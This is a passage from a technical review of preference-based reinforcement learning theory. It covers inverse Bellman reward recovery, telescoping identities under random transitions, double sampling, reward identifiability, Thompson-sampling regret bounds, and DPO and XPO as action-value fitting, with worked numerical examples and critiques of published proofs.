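The implied rewards may still be implausible. In Feng and Fu's class, fₕ ranges from 0 to the number of steps left, so a candidate for a ten-step problem can imply a return as low as −45, although true returns lie between 0 and 10. At differences that large, the logistic curve is far flatter than κ allows for, so a designer who knows the range of the true rewards has good reason to discard such candidates.

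The implied reward minus the true reward is fₕ − (Tf)ₕ, the Bellman error of f. The error in an implied return is therefore the sum of the Bellman errors along the trajectory, and labels on whole trajectories constrain only this sum. A candidate with a Bellman error of 0.3 at one step and −0.3 at the next still predicts the right labels if every trajectory in the data incurs both errors.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used the formula to train robot controllers without a reward network. Their version multiplies future rewards by a discount factor γ and starts from the values of a fixed policy π:

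r(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − γE[V^π(s′)].

This recovers the reward for any policy π, including a bad one, so a function Q^π that fits every label may still be that of a poor policy. The algorithm therefore alternates between adjusting Q to fit the labels, using the current estimates of next-state values, and moving those estimates towards the values of a better policy.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on eight simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, using labels from people. They report that it scored higher than their own reward-model baseline, or within about 5% of it, on six tasks. Its average score was higher on only two, and on one hopping task it scored 75 against the baseline's 103. It had about 20% fewer parameters, and its results varied less between runs. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can do without a separate reward network, but not that an action-value function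 fits human labels better.

Feng and Fu assume for simplicity that the transition probabilities are available. When they are not, Feng and Fu propose to estimate the probability of s′ after (s, a) as the share of past visits to (s, a) that led to s′. They state that the resulting error shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, uniformly over all state–action pairs. That cannot be true of pairs the learner has never visited, which are nearly all pairs in a large environment. If the learner has visited a pair exactly once, the estimate gives probability 1 to the next state observed, so the expected next value is the value of that one state, which is correct only if the transition is deterministic.

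### Deterministic transitions

When each action has only one possible next state, the trajectory itself records that state, and the learner can read off Vₕ₊₁ without a transition model. Adding up the inverse Bellman formula over the steps gives

r(τ) = Σ [Qₕ*(sₕ, aₕ) − Vₕ₊₁*(sₕ₊₁)].

Each value Vₕ₊₁*(sₕ₊₁) is subtracted at one step, and the next step starts from the same state. Pairing each value with the following step instead gives

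r(τ) = V₁*(s₁) + Σ [Qₕ*(sₕ, aₕ) − Vₕ*(sₕ)].

The terms in the second sum are advantages, which are zero for optimal actions and negative for the rest. A trajectory's return is therefore the best possible return from its first state, minus the return lost to each suboptimal action. If two responses to the same prompt are optimal except that one contains a token with an advantage of −1, that response has a 27% chance of being preferred.

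Chen, Jia and colleagues apply this telescoping identity to every candidate f, which turns an action-value class into a class of return models. Their algorithm for deterministic environments fits these models to observed numerical returns by least squares. It solves a single maximisation in each round, whereas their general algorithm, which allows random transitions and fits a reward class alongside the action-value class, solves a max–min problem. However, the number of episodes in its guarantee grows with H⁴ instead of H³. Their theorem for comparisons extends the general algorithm, so it still requires a reward class and completeness.

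### A two-step example

Randomness makes the telescoping identity fail even when the learner has the exact Q*. Suppose the first action is L or R, and both give a reward of 0.2. L always leads to state x, while R leads to y or z with probability 1/2 each. The best second action gives a reward of 0.5 at x, 1 at y and 0 at z. State x also has a worse action, b, with reward 0.

The next state is worth 0.5 after L and 0.5 on average after R, so Q₁*(L) = Q₁*(R) = 0.7. With known transitions, the inverse formula recovers a reward of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for both actions, as it should. The telescoping sum instead subtracts the value of the state that the trajectory actually reached:

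| Trajectory | True return | Telescoping sum |
|---|---|---|
| L, x, best action | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | (0.7 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| L, x, action b | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | (0.7 − 0.5) + 0 = 0.2 |
| R, y, best action | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | (0.7 − 1) + 1 = 0.7 |
| R, z, best action | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | (0.7 − 0) + 0 = 0.7 |

The sum is correct for both trajectories through x. It gives 0.7 for both the best trajectory through y and the best trajectory through z, although their true returns differ by 1. A person who judges by returns prefers the trajectory through y with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but the sum predicts 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 would be right for someone who judged the decision to take R and ignored its outcome. Each step adds an error to the sum equal to the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state actually reached, so the sum leaves out the effect of luck on the return.

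Changing f does not solve this problem. For any f, the best trajectories through y and z both receive the score f₁(R), because the value subtracted at the first step is added back at the second. A learner that fits the sum to labels can even choose the wrong action. Suppose that L always returns 1, that R returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and that no choices remain after the first step. In comparisons with L, a trajectory through R is preferred almost every time if it returns 10 and 27% of the time if it returns 0, so it is preferred about 42% of the time overall. The best fit therefore puts f₁(R) about 0.34 below f₁(L), and the greedy policy picks L even though R returns 2 on average.

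Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, see the same obstacle for direct preference optimisation, a language-model method based on a KL-regularised version of the identity. They prove their results only for deterministic transitions and doubt that the method suits random transitions without further changes.

Q* also does not determine the rewards if the transition probabilities are unknown, so it does not determine the preference probabilities either. In the original example, suppose that R led to y with probability 0.7 and that all the action-values stayed the same. The next state after R would then be worth 0.7 on average, so the first reward for R would have to be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 instead of 0.2. The best trajectory through y would return 1.0 instead of 1.2, and the probability that it is preferred to the best trajectory through x would fall from 62% to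 57%.

### Double sampling

Using one observed next state in place of an average also causes trouble when the learner sees the rewards and only wants to reduce its Bellman errors. The error it can compute from one observed step is

δ = fₕ(s, a) − rₕ(s, a) − Vₕ₊₁^f(s′).

Since s′ is random, δ is random too, and its mean is the Bellman error. The mean square of any random quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. The only random term in δ is the value of the next state, so

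E[δ²] = (Bellman error)² + Var(Vₕ₊₁^f(s′)).

The second term does harm because it varies with the candidate f. A learner that minimises the average of δ² therefore favours candidates that give similar values to all the states an action can reach. Suppose that in the example the learner observes every reward and has unlimited data on R. With the correct values of 1 for y and 0 for z, δ at the first step is −0.5 or 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25, and the loss at the second step is zero. If the learner instead assigns 0.75 to y and 0.25 to z, the loss is 0.0625 at each step, or 0.125 in total. This is the smallest possible total, so the learner settles on the wrong values for both y and z.

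The problem is named after one of its solutions, which is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply the two resulting errors, δ and δ′. The expected product is the square of the Bellman error, with no variance term. For the correct values in the example, the product is 0.25 when both draws give the same state and −0.25 when they differ, which averages to zero. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can provide both draws, but a recorded episode has only one next state at each step.

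Chen, Jia and colleagues instead subtract the variance term, which they estimate with a second regression over a helper class. In the example, with completeness and unlimited data, the correct values then have a total loss of zero, while the wrong values still have a loss of 0.0625 from the second step. The second regression turns their general algorithm into a max–min problem.

Using a single sampled next state causes no bias if Q is fixed and the learner only fits a reward to it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), which learns from expert demonstrations, trains a reward network by least squares on targets of the form Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The variance of these targets does not depend on the network, so the best fit is the average target, which is the correct reward. In the example, with γ = 1, the targets for R are −0.3 and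 0.7, which average 0.2. The paper also clips extreme targets to stabilise training, which can reintroduce bias. Clipping at ±0.5 would change the targets to −0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.1.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons may be consistent with many action-value functions. A constant added to every reward cancels out of any comparison between trajectories of equal length, but it changes all the action-values. Hejna and Sadigh found that this can stop their algorithm from converging, since the implied rewards can keep rising without affecting the labels. They therefore penalize the squares of the implied rewards, which selects the solution closest to zero. Without the penalty, the average score fell from 74 to 10 on a hopping task and from 58 to 14 on a can-moving task.

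Optimistic learners face a similar danger, because adding a constant to every return raises a candidate's value in the first state without worsening its fit. Chen, Jia and colleagues therefore subtract the estimated return of a reference policy in their algorithm for comparisons, much as Zhan and colleagues do with a fixed dataset.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if episodes can end early. A walking robot that earns 1 extra per step has reason to stay upright, while one that loses 1 per step may do better by falling over and ending the episode. Comparisons of clips of equal length cannot show which constant is right. A penalty that pulls the rewards towards zero therefore fixes the constant by assumption.

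A second kind of ambiguity depends on the state. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, takes any function Φₕ of the state, with Φ equal to zero after the last step, and changes the rewards to

r′ₕ = rₕ + Φₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Φₕ(sₕ).

Along a trajectory, every potential except the first cancels, so the new return is r(τ) − Φ₁(s₁), and the difference in return between two trajectories from the same first state doesn't change. The action-value Qₕ(s, a) and the state value Vₕ(s) both fall by Φₕ(s), so every advantage and the greedy policy stay the same.

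In the example, the rewards might be 0.2 for L and 0.5 and 0 for the two actions at x. Or they might be 0 for L and 0.7 and 0.2 for the two actions. The returns through x are 0.7 and 0.2 in both cases, so comparing whole trajectories cannot distinguish the two cases. Each action-value at x differs by 0.2 between the cases, but b is worse than the best action by 0.5 in both.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories in a discounted problem without a fixed horizon. They proved that these comparisons determine everything about the reward except potential shaping and the rewards of transitions that the learner can never reach. The potential must be the same in all possible first states, because the comparisons may pair trajectories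 that start in different states. If both trajectories in every pair share a prompt, the potential can differ between prompts.

With deterministic transitions, comparisons therefore determine the advantage of each action in a reachable state, which is enough to act optimally. The advantage is the difference between the returns of two trajectories that follow the same path to that state. One then takes the given action, the other takes the best action, and both act optimally afterward. An action-value class does not have to contain Q* itself, because Q* shifted by any function of the state predicts the same labels for pairs with a common first state. For example, subtracting V* from Q* gives the advantage function, which is the optimal action-value function for a shaped reward.

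Comparisons of shorter fragments can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if people can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, the labels determine the reward of every possible transition. If people prefer a single transition to the empty fragment 73% of the time, that transition's reward is 1. It is hard to see how a person would judge in practice whether one transition is better than nothing.

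Random transitions limit shaping when the reward may depend only on the current state and action, because the reward for R then cannot include a potential that differs between y and z. The learner can shift the values of both states by the same amount and adjust the reward for R, but shifting only one would change the returns.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies expert demonstrations and uses a form of shaping that replaces the next state's potential with its expected value. In the example, this shaping can lower every reward at y by 0.4 and raise the reward for R by 0.2. Q₁*(R) is still 0.7 and all the advantages are unchanged, so an expert would behave the same way. But the best trajectories through y and z now return 1.0 and 0.4, and the one through y is preferred 65% of the time instead of 73%. Comparisons can therefore distinguish some rewards that demonstrations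 cannot.

Conversely, two reward functions can have the same Q* but predict different preferences if the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose R gives 0.4 on reaching y and 0 on reaching z, instead of 0.2 in both cases. The average is the same, so Q* does not change, but the difference in returns grows from 1 to 1.4 and the probability of preferring y rises to 80%. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with known transitions, Q* determines such rewards only up to changes that preserve their average over next states. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by giving the reward at the following step, when the state is already y or z.

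As with a reward model, the transition probabilities must come from a source other than the labels. If the original rewards stayed fixed and the probability of y rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the value of R would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, but the preference probabilities would not change.

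## Exploring with an action-value class: Thompson sampling

Once a learner can turn a candidate action-value function into preference probabilities, it can also use the labels to decide what to try next. Feng and Fu do this with Thompson sampling. The learner draws one candidate at random, in proportion to how plausible it is given the data, and acts as if it were correct. An optimistic algorithm such as GOLF instead searches all the plausible candidates for the one with the highest predicted return. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), who introduced GOLF in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, acknowledge that no efficient method exists for this search in general. Thompson sampling avoids the search but needs a posterior distribution over action-value functions, which is also hard to compute for a large class.

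### The algorithm

The learner starts with a prior distribution p₀ over the action-value class and a policy that acts uniformly at random. In each round t it takes four steps:

1. It draws a function fᵗ from the posterior, given all earlier comparisons.
2. It computes the greedy policy πₜ of fᵗ.
3. It runs πₜ and the previous round's policy πₜ₋₁ once each, and a person picks the better of the two trajectories.
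4. It adds the comparison to the data.

The posterior probability of f is proportional to

p₀(f) · Π σ(r^f(τ⁺) − r^f(τ⁻)),

where the product runs over all comparisons and r^f(τ) is the return that f implies through the inverse Bellman formula.

Suppose an episode is a single choice between L and R. Candidate A assigns L a value 1 higher than R's, candidate B assigns R a value 2 higher than L's, and the prior gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. A person then prefers L. This preference has probability 0.73 under A and 0.12 under B, so the posterior probability of A rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) ≈ 0.86. In the next round the learner picks L with probability 0.86 and R with probability 0.14, so it keeps trying R as long as B remains plausible, without an explicit exploration bonus.

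The idea of using the previous round's policy as the opponent comes from Wu and Sun, who point out that two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic, so comparing them reveals little. This choice also simplifies the regret analysis. Each policy runs once as the new policy and once as the opponent, so the total regret is at most about twice the regret of the new policies.

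### The Bellman eluder dimension

Feng and Fu measure the difficulty of exploration by the Bellman eluder dimension, which Jin and colleagues introduced for learners that see rewards. It counts surprises, like the eluder dimension of a reward class, but the surprises concern Bellman errors. Let eₕ = fₕ − (Tf)ₕ be the Bellman error of a candidate f at step h, and let E_π[eₕ] be its average over the state–action pairs that policy π visits at that step. A policy π is ε-independent of earlier policies π₁, …, πₙ if some candidate has

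√(Σ (E_πᵢ[eₕ])²) ≤ ε but |E_π[eₕ]| > ε.

In words, the candidate looks nearly correct on everything the learner has tried but is still wrong about π. The dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each is ε′-independent of its predecessors, with the same ε′ ≥ ε throughout. The learner takes the largest such length over all steps h. This definition generalises the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which none is a linear combination of the earlier ones.

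For example, suppose a delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes at some step. Each candidate's error on a route is u times the share of the route on roads plus v times the share on footpaths, and candidates differ only in u and v. If a candidate has almost no error on an all-road route and an all-footpath route, then u and v are both close to zero, so its error on the other 998 routes is small too. The dimension is about 2, up to a logarithmic factor. If the class instead lets a candidate be wrong about any single route and right about all the others, a candidate's accuracy on the routes already tried doesn't limit its error on a new one, and the dimension is 1,000.

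The measure can be small for classes on which older measures are very large. Jin and colleagues prove that for any number m, there is a problem with a Bellman eluder dimension of at most 5 in which both the ordinary eluder dimension of the action-value class and the Bellman rank are at least m, where Bellman rank is an earlier measure based on a linear structure of Bellman errors. They also allow single state–action pairs in place of policies in the definition of the Bellman eluder dimension, and use whichever version gives the smaller number.

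### The regret bound and its proof

The main theorem of Feng and Fu bounds the regret after t rounds by a constant times

H · √(d · t · β), with β = 98κ² · log(2H𝒩/δ).

Here, d is the Bellman eluder dimension, 𝒩 is the bracketing number of the class at a single step, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. GOLF has a bound of the same form, H√(dtβ), but its β contains no κ because it observes rewards.

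Whether the bound is informative depends largely on κ. Two policies run in each round and each falls short by at most H, so the regret after t rounds is at most 2Ht. Even if the hidden constant is 1, the theorem improves on this trivial limit only once t exceeds dβ/4. When the horizon, the dimension and the logarithm are all 10, that threshold is about 10,000 rounds for κ = 2, the figure the paper gives for the logistic link. The paper's definition instead implies a κ of about 22,000, which raises the threshold to about 1.2 trillion rounds.

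The proof first replaces the unknown optimal value with a value the learner can compute. Given the past comparisons, the sampled function fᵗ and the true function Q* have the same distribution, so the return that fᵗ predicts for its own greedy policy πₜ equals the true optimal return on average. The regret of πₜ is therefore, on average, the amount by which fᵗ overestimates that policy's return. In GOLF, a similar replacement works because the chosen candidate's predicted return is, with high probability, at least the optimal return.

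The next step expresses this overrating as a sum of Bellman errors:

f₁(s₁, a₁) − V₁^π(s₁) = Σ E_π[eₕ], where π is the greedy policy of f and a₁ is its first action.

The identity holds because the greedy policy takes the action whose value the Bellman operator used at the previous step. Each of these values appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the prediction at the start and the true rewards.

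The proof ends with a pigeonhole argument from Jin and colleagues. Suppose that in every round the current candidate's squared average Bellman errors on all earlier policies add up to at most β. If the candidate's error on its own new policy exceeds ε in more than about d·m rounds, then in one of those rounds the new policy must depend on m separate groups of earlier ones. The candidate's squared errors on each group then add up to more than ε², which makes the total more than mε², so m is less than β/ε². Errors above ε can therefore occur in only about d(β/ε² + 1) rounds. With d = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 200 rounds, however long the learning lasts. Summing over errors of all sizes gives a total of order √(dβt) for each step, and summing over the H steps gives the theorem.

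Replacing Q* with fᵗ is valid only on average over the prior, so Feng and Fu define regret in their Bayesian setting as an average over the prior. The guarantee is weak for a person whose tastes are unlikely under the prior. If the true function has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, its regret could be 1,000 times the average without contradicting the bound.

### From labels to errors at single steps

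The pigeonhole argument needs past Bellman errors to be small at every step. GOLF can ensure this because it receives the reward at every step and fits each step separately. In preference learning, the small errors have to follow from the labels, and on a close reading, Appendix B of the paper does not justify the claim that they do.

The appendix uses a lemma from Wu and Sun. The lemma assumes that a learner observes a point x and then a yes-or-no label, which is yes with probability Φ(g*(x)) for an unknown function g*. Under this assumption, the functions that remain plausible must nearly agree with g* on the observed points. Wu and Sun let x be a pair of trajectories and g* the difference between their returns, which determines the label's probability. Feng and Fu let x be the state–action pair at step h and g* be Qₕ*, and apply the lemma to each step's class in turn. But no label's probability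 depends on Qₕ*(sₕ, aₕ) alone, so the lemma's assumption fails.

A two-step example shows that the conclusion also fails. The first step has one action, which earns 0.5. The second has a good action that earns 0.6 and a bad one that earns 0.2.

| | First step | Second step, good action | Second step, bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True action-values | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shifted candidate | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
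| Rewards the candidate implies | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bellman error of the candidate | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The shifted candidate implies returns of 1.1 and 0.7 for the two trajectories, just as the true values do, so no comparison can distinguish it from the true values. Its squared Bellman error at the second step is 0.09 in every round, so the sum of these errors grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the limit claimed in the appendix grows only logarithmically. The theorem's other assumptions can all hold here if the class contains the true values at each step, the same values raised by 0.3, and everything in between.

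This example refutes the lemma but not the theorem, because the errors of −0.3 and 0.3 cancel and the candidate's greedy policy is optimal. The paper's simulation may show the same effect. Feng and Fu ran an approximate version of the algorithm on a random problem with 15 state–action pairs. The regret per round fell to about zero, although the learned action-values settled at numbers different from the true ones. A shift like the one in the table would produce this pattern, but so could the approximation of the posterior. The simulation covers a single small problem and no competing algorithm, so it provides little evidence about large classes.

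The appendix has a second gap. The appendix bounds the error in the Bellman operator's output by the error of fₕ₊₁ on state–action pairs in the data, but the operator takes the largest value over all next actions, including those the learner has not tried. Suppose the data contain only an action worth 0.5, and a candidate values it correctly but values an untried action at 1 when it is worth 0. The operator's output is then 0.5 too high, even though the candidate fits the data perfectly.

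A different argument might still prove a bound of this form, but that can't be assumed, because Chen, Jia and colleagues proved that some problems that are easy when the learner sees a reward at each step take exponentially more episodes when it sees only the outcome of the whole episode. The current preprint by Feng and Fu has the same text as the first version from May 2025, so it still has both gaps.

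### Averaged functions and unknown transitions

The theorem also requires more than realizability and completeness of the original class. Feng and Fu treat the true action-value function as random and work with its posterior mean. They therefore enlarge the class to include every possible posterior mean and assume that the enlarged class is complete.

Adding averages, like adding other functions, can destroy completeness. Suppose two candidate functions both assign 1 to the only first-step action, which earns no reward. For the two second-step actions, one assigns the values (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The Bellman operator maps either second-step function to a first-step value of 1, but it maps their equal mixture to 0.5. Every mixture of the candidates has a first-step value of 1, so the designer has to add more functions to restore completeness.

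For a linear class the enlargement is harmless, since averages of linear functions are linear. For a finite class, Feng and Fu note that the regret may be linear in the number of rounds T, which would make the guarantee worthless. They reason that T labels have 2^T possible combinations, each with its own posterior average, so the logarithm of the enlarged class's size may grow like T. This is too pessimistic when T is large, because all the averages of N functions are weighted sums of those same functions, so the logarithm of their covering number is at most of order N, up to logarithmic factors. Still, for a class of a million functions, this replaces a logarithm of about 14 in the bound with a term of about 1,000,000. The paper leaves open which other classes stay small enough after the enlargement.

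The enlarged class is necessary only for the proof. The algorithm never uses an average, because each draw from the posterior is a member of the original class.

The paper calls the algorithm model-free, but computing the likelihood requires transition probabilities to convert f into returns. Feng and Fu propose using visit counts instead, which are adequate for small tables and unnecessary for text generation. When transitions are random and the state space is large, as with camera images, almost no state–action pair occurs twice. Counting then reduces the implied return to the telescoping sum, which can lead the learner to the wrong policy. Such problems require a class of transition models that generalises across states.

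### Sampling rewards and transitions instead

Wu and Sun use such a class. Their algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), updates a posterior over reward functions from the labels and a posterior over transition functions from the observed steps. In each round, it samples a reward function and a transition function from these posteriors, computes the best policy for the pair, and compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

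It also decides whether the comparison is worth a person's time. It asks for a label only if two random draws from the reward posterior disagree, on average, by more than ε about the difference between the two returns. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

Tε + H² · d_P · √(T · log 𝒩_P) + κ · d_R · √(T · log 𝒩_R).

The first term accounts for the skipped labels. The second comes from the transition class, with eluder dimension d_P and bracketing number 𝒩_P. The third comes from the reward class, but d_R and 𝒩_R refer to the differences in return between pairs of trajectories. Wu and Sun say that preference labels cannot guarantee an accurate reward for each state–action pair. Feng and Fu's appendix assumes that kind of guarantee for action-values.

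Return differences are sufficient because the opponent is the previous round's policy, which past data determine. Given those data, the sampled reward and the true reward have the same distribution, so the opponent's expected return is the same under both. The proof can therefore subtract that return from each side, leaving only the error in the difference between the two policies' returns, which the labels bound.

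Raising the threshold ε reduces the number of labels but increases regret. If ε = T^(−b) for some b up to 1/2, the regret is of order T^(1−b) and the number of labels is of order T^(2b). Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 with a label in every round, while b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 labels. An earlier lower bound for one-step problems shows that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off scales with T.

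The analysis also gives a sound guarantee for the action-value version when the transitions are known. Action-value functions and per-step rewards then correspond one to one, so drawing f from its posterior is the same as drawing the corresponding reward from the reward posterior. If all the implied rewards lie between 0 and 1, Feng and Fu's algorithm is therefore PbTS with a label in every round, and the PbTS bound applies without its first two terms. This guarantee needs neither completeness nor the enlarged class. However, it uses the eluder dimension of return differences instead of the Bellman eluder dimension, so the advantage claimed in the theorem for an action-value class disappears.

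Feng and Fu say their theorem is, to their knowledge, the first eluder-type regret bound for RLHF. As worded, the claim is wrong, because the 2023 bound for PbTS and the bound that Chen, Zhong and colleagues proved in 2022 both depend on eluder dimensions. A narrower claim, that it is the first regret bound for trajectory comparisons in terms of the *Bellman* eluder dimension, would depend on a proof that does not yet hold.

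Both Thompson sampling algorithms have guarantees only on average over a known prior, and both need approximations without guarantees to compute the posterior. Wu and Sun avoid these limitations with a separate algorithm for linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. It fits a reward vector to the labels by maximum likelihood, fits the expected value of the next state by least squares, and adds Gaussian noise to both. The learner then acts greedily on the sum of the two noisy estimates, which is an action-value function. The later method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues similarly adds noise to its reward estimate.

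For small ε, the leading term of the algorithm's regret bound is of order d³ · H^(5/2) · √((κ + B²)T), where B bounds the size of the reward vector. The bound holds for every linear MDP, without a prior, and grows with √κ instead of κ. With the logistic link and finitely many actions, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Wu and Sun describe it as the first preference-based method to combine polynomial running time with sublinear worst-case regret, even in the tabular setting. The difficulty with completeness does not arise, because the Bellman operator of a linear MDP maps any function to a linear one.

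## Language-model policies as implicit action-value functions

Preference training for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, every policy corresponds to an action-value function, so an algorithm can fit the policy directly to comparisons, without a reward model or a planning step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. Xie and colleagues used the same correspondence to build an exploration algorithm with guarantees, and later work has improved how those guarantees depend on the range of the rewards.

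### The KL-regularised objective

The starting model, or reference policy π_ref, usually comes from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The KL-regularised objective is

J_β(π) = E_π[r(τ) − β·log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))],

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions in τ. The expected log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, and β sets its price. If π makes a response 100 times as likely as π_ref does, that response incurs a penalty of 4.6β.

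Suppose a candidate function f gives a value to each action in a state s. The best distribution over actions maximises the average of f(s, a) − β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). To find it, define

V^f(s) = β·log Σ π_ref(a|s)·exp(f(s, a)/β), summed over the actions a, and

π_f(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((f(s, a) − V^f(s))/β).

Subtracting V^f(s) makes the probabilities of π_f sum to 1. Solving the second line for f(s, a) and substituting the result into the average gives V^f(s) − β·KL(π ‖ π_f). The divergence is zero when π equals π_f and positive otherwise, so π_f is the best policy in this state and V^f(s) is its value.

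V^f is a soft maximum. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the reference policy picks them equally often, V^f is 0.93 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10. It approaches the true maximum as β shrinks and the reference policy's average as β grows. The soft Bellman operator uses V^f in place of the maximum over next actions:

(T_β f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V^f(s′)],

with a value of zero after the last step. Working backwards from the last step gives the only function that T_β leaves unchanged, Q*_β. The optimal policy for the whole problem is π_f with f = Q*_β. In each state it is proportional to the reference policy times exp(Q*_β/β).

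### DPO as action-value fitting

The definition of π_f implies that, at each step,

β·log(π_f(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = f(s, a) − V^f(s).

With deterministic transitions, the next state is certain, so (T_β f)(sₕ, aₕ) is just rₕ + V^f(sₕ₊₁). The right-hand side therefore equals rₕ + V^f(sₕ₊₁) − V^f(sₕ) plus the Bellman error f − T_β f. Adding up the steps cancels every value except the first, as in the unregularised identity:

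β·log(π_f(τ)/π_ref(τ)) = r(τ) − V^f(s₁) + Σ (f − T_β f)(sₕ, aₕ).

For Q*_β the Bellman errors are zero, so the scaled log ratio of a response equals its return minus a constant for the prompt. That constant cancels when two responses share a prompt. DPO therefore puts the log ratios where a reward model would put returns, and minimises

−Σ log σ(β·log(π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺)) − β·log(π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻))).

A search over policies is also a search over action-value functions. Any policy π that gives every action a positive probability equals π_f when f(s, a) = β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s), where v can be any function of the state. DPO therefore fits an action-value function up to an additive constant in each state. In the unregularised case, comparisons also determine the function only up to such a constant.

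The original derivation of DPO treated the whole response as one action. *From r to Q* instead treats each token as an action. Its definition of Q* includes the term β·log π_ref(a|s), so that the policy is proportional to exp(Q*/β) and the model's logits, the scores from which it computes token probabilities, are the action-values. The paper also proves that reward functions and optimal soft action-value functions correspond one to one in the token-level MDP, and concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft action-value function for some reward. This is true even of an untrained network, so whether the implied reward is sensible depends on the preference labels.

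The token-level reading leaves the loss unchanged, because π(τ) is a product of token probabilities in either derivation. It does, however, explain what the ratio for a single token measures. Suppose a response has two tokens, the reference policy chooses between two options with equal probability each time, and β = 1. Only the response AC earns a reward, which is 1. The soft value is then 0.36 at the start, 0.62 after A and 0 after B. The optimal policy has these log ratios:

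| Response | Return | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| AD | 0 | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| BC or BD | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

Each sum equals the return minus 0.36. Token A gets credit although no reward arrives with it, because the reward can still be reached after A but not after B. In general, a token's log ratio is the sum of its reward and the change in soft value, divided by β. This is potential shaping, so DPO can represent any per-token reward up to a change that doesn't affect the best policy. The split of credit between tokens is exact only at the optimum. After training on a limited number of labels, it depends on how the network generalises.

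If the same sum is stopped partway through a response, it equals the rewards so far plus the soft value of what can follow, minus the starting value. A search algorithm needs a score like this to decide which unfinished responses to extend. *From r to Q* reports that simple beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step, gave noticeably better results than ordinary sampling from a DPO model.

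The identity also explains the same paper's observation that the implied rewards fall during training. At the start, π equals π_ref, so all log ratios are zero. Their average over responses from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If the training responses came from the reference policy, the implied rewards must therefore fall on average, even though those of preferred responses may still rise relative to those of rejected ones.

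### When the current policy never finds the better answer

DPO was designed for a fixed dataset. Online DPO samples pairs of responses from its current policy, obtains labels for them, and refits the policy as new labels arrive. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can take a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Their example has one state and two actions, a with reward 1 and b with reward 1/2. The reference policy picks a with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and the learner chooses between two policies, the reference and the optimum.

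At β = 0.01, ε is about 4 in a million. Always choosing a incurs a penalty of 0.125 but gains almost 0.5 in reward, so the optimal policy picks a nearly every time. But online DPO starts from the reference policy and almost always draws b twice. Comparing b with itself gives both policies the same loss, so these comparisons provide no basis for leaving the reference policy. With a probability of roughly 37%, this continues for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000, and the policy's objective value stays at least 1/8 below the best throughout.

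The proof assumes that the learner keeps the reference policy when the two losses are equal. Breaking ties the other way would solve this problem immediately, but a learner has no general way to pick the right one from several equally good fits. The proposition also requires β to be below about 0.087, and at β = 0.05 the guaranteed delay is only six rounds.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

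Xie and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss. Their algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), starts from the reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a prompt, one response τ from the current policy and one response τ̃ from the reference policy.
2. A person or a preference model picks the better of the two.
3. It adds the pair to the data.
4. It chooses the policy in the class that minimises the DPO loss plus α·Σ log π(τ̃), where the sum runs over all the reference responses drawn so far.

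The last term favours policies that make the reference responses less likely. By the identity, an optimal policy satisfies

V*(s₁) − r(τ̃) = −β·log(π*(τ̃)/π_ref(τ̃)).

A candidate that gives τ̃ a low probability therefore implies that the best achievable value is far above the return of τ̃. Among candidates that fit the labels about equally well, minimising log π(τ̃) selects the one that implies the largest gap. This provides the optimism of GOLF without explicit values or a search over a confidence set.

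In the two-action example, the first reference response is almost certainly b. The DPO loss does not distinguish the two policies, but the optimal policy gives b a far lower probability, so XPO switches to the optimal policy after one round. The next comparisons are mostly between a and b, and a wins 62% of these, which supports the switch. If a had been the worse action, the learner would have used these labels to switch back.

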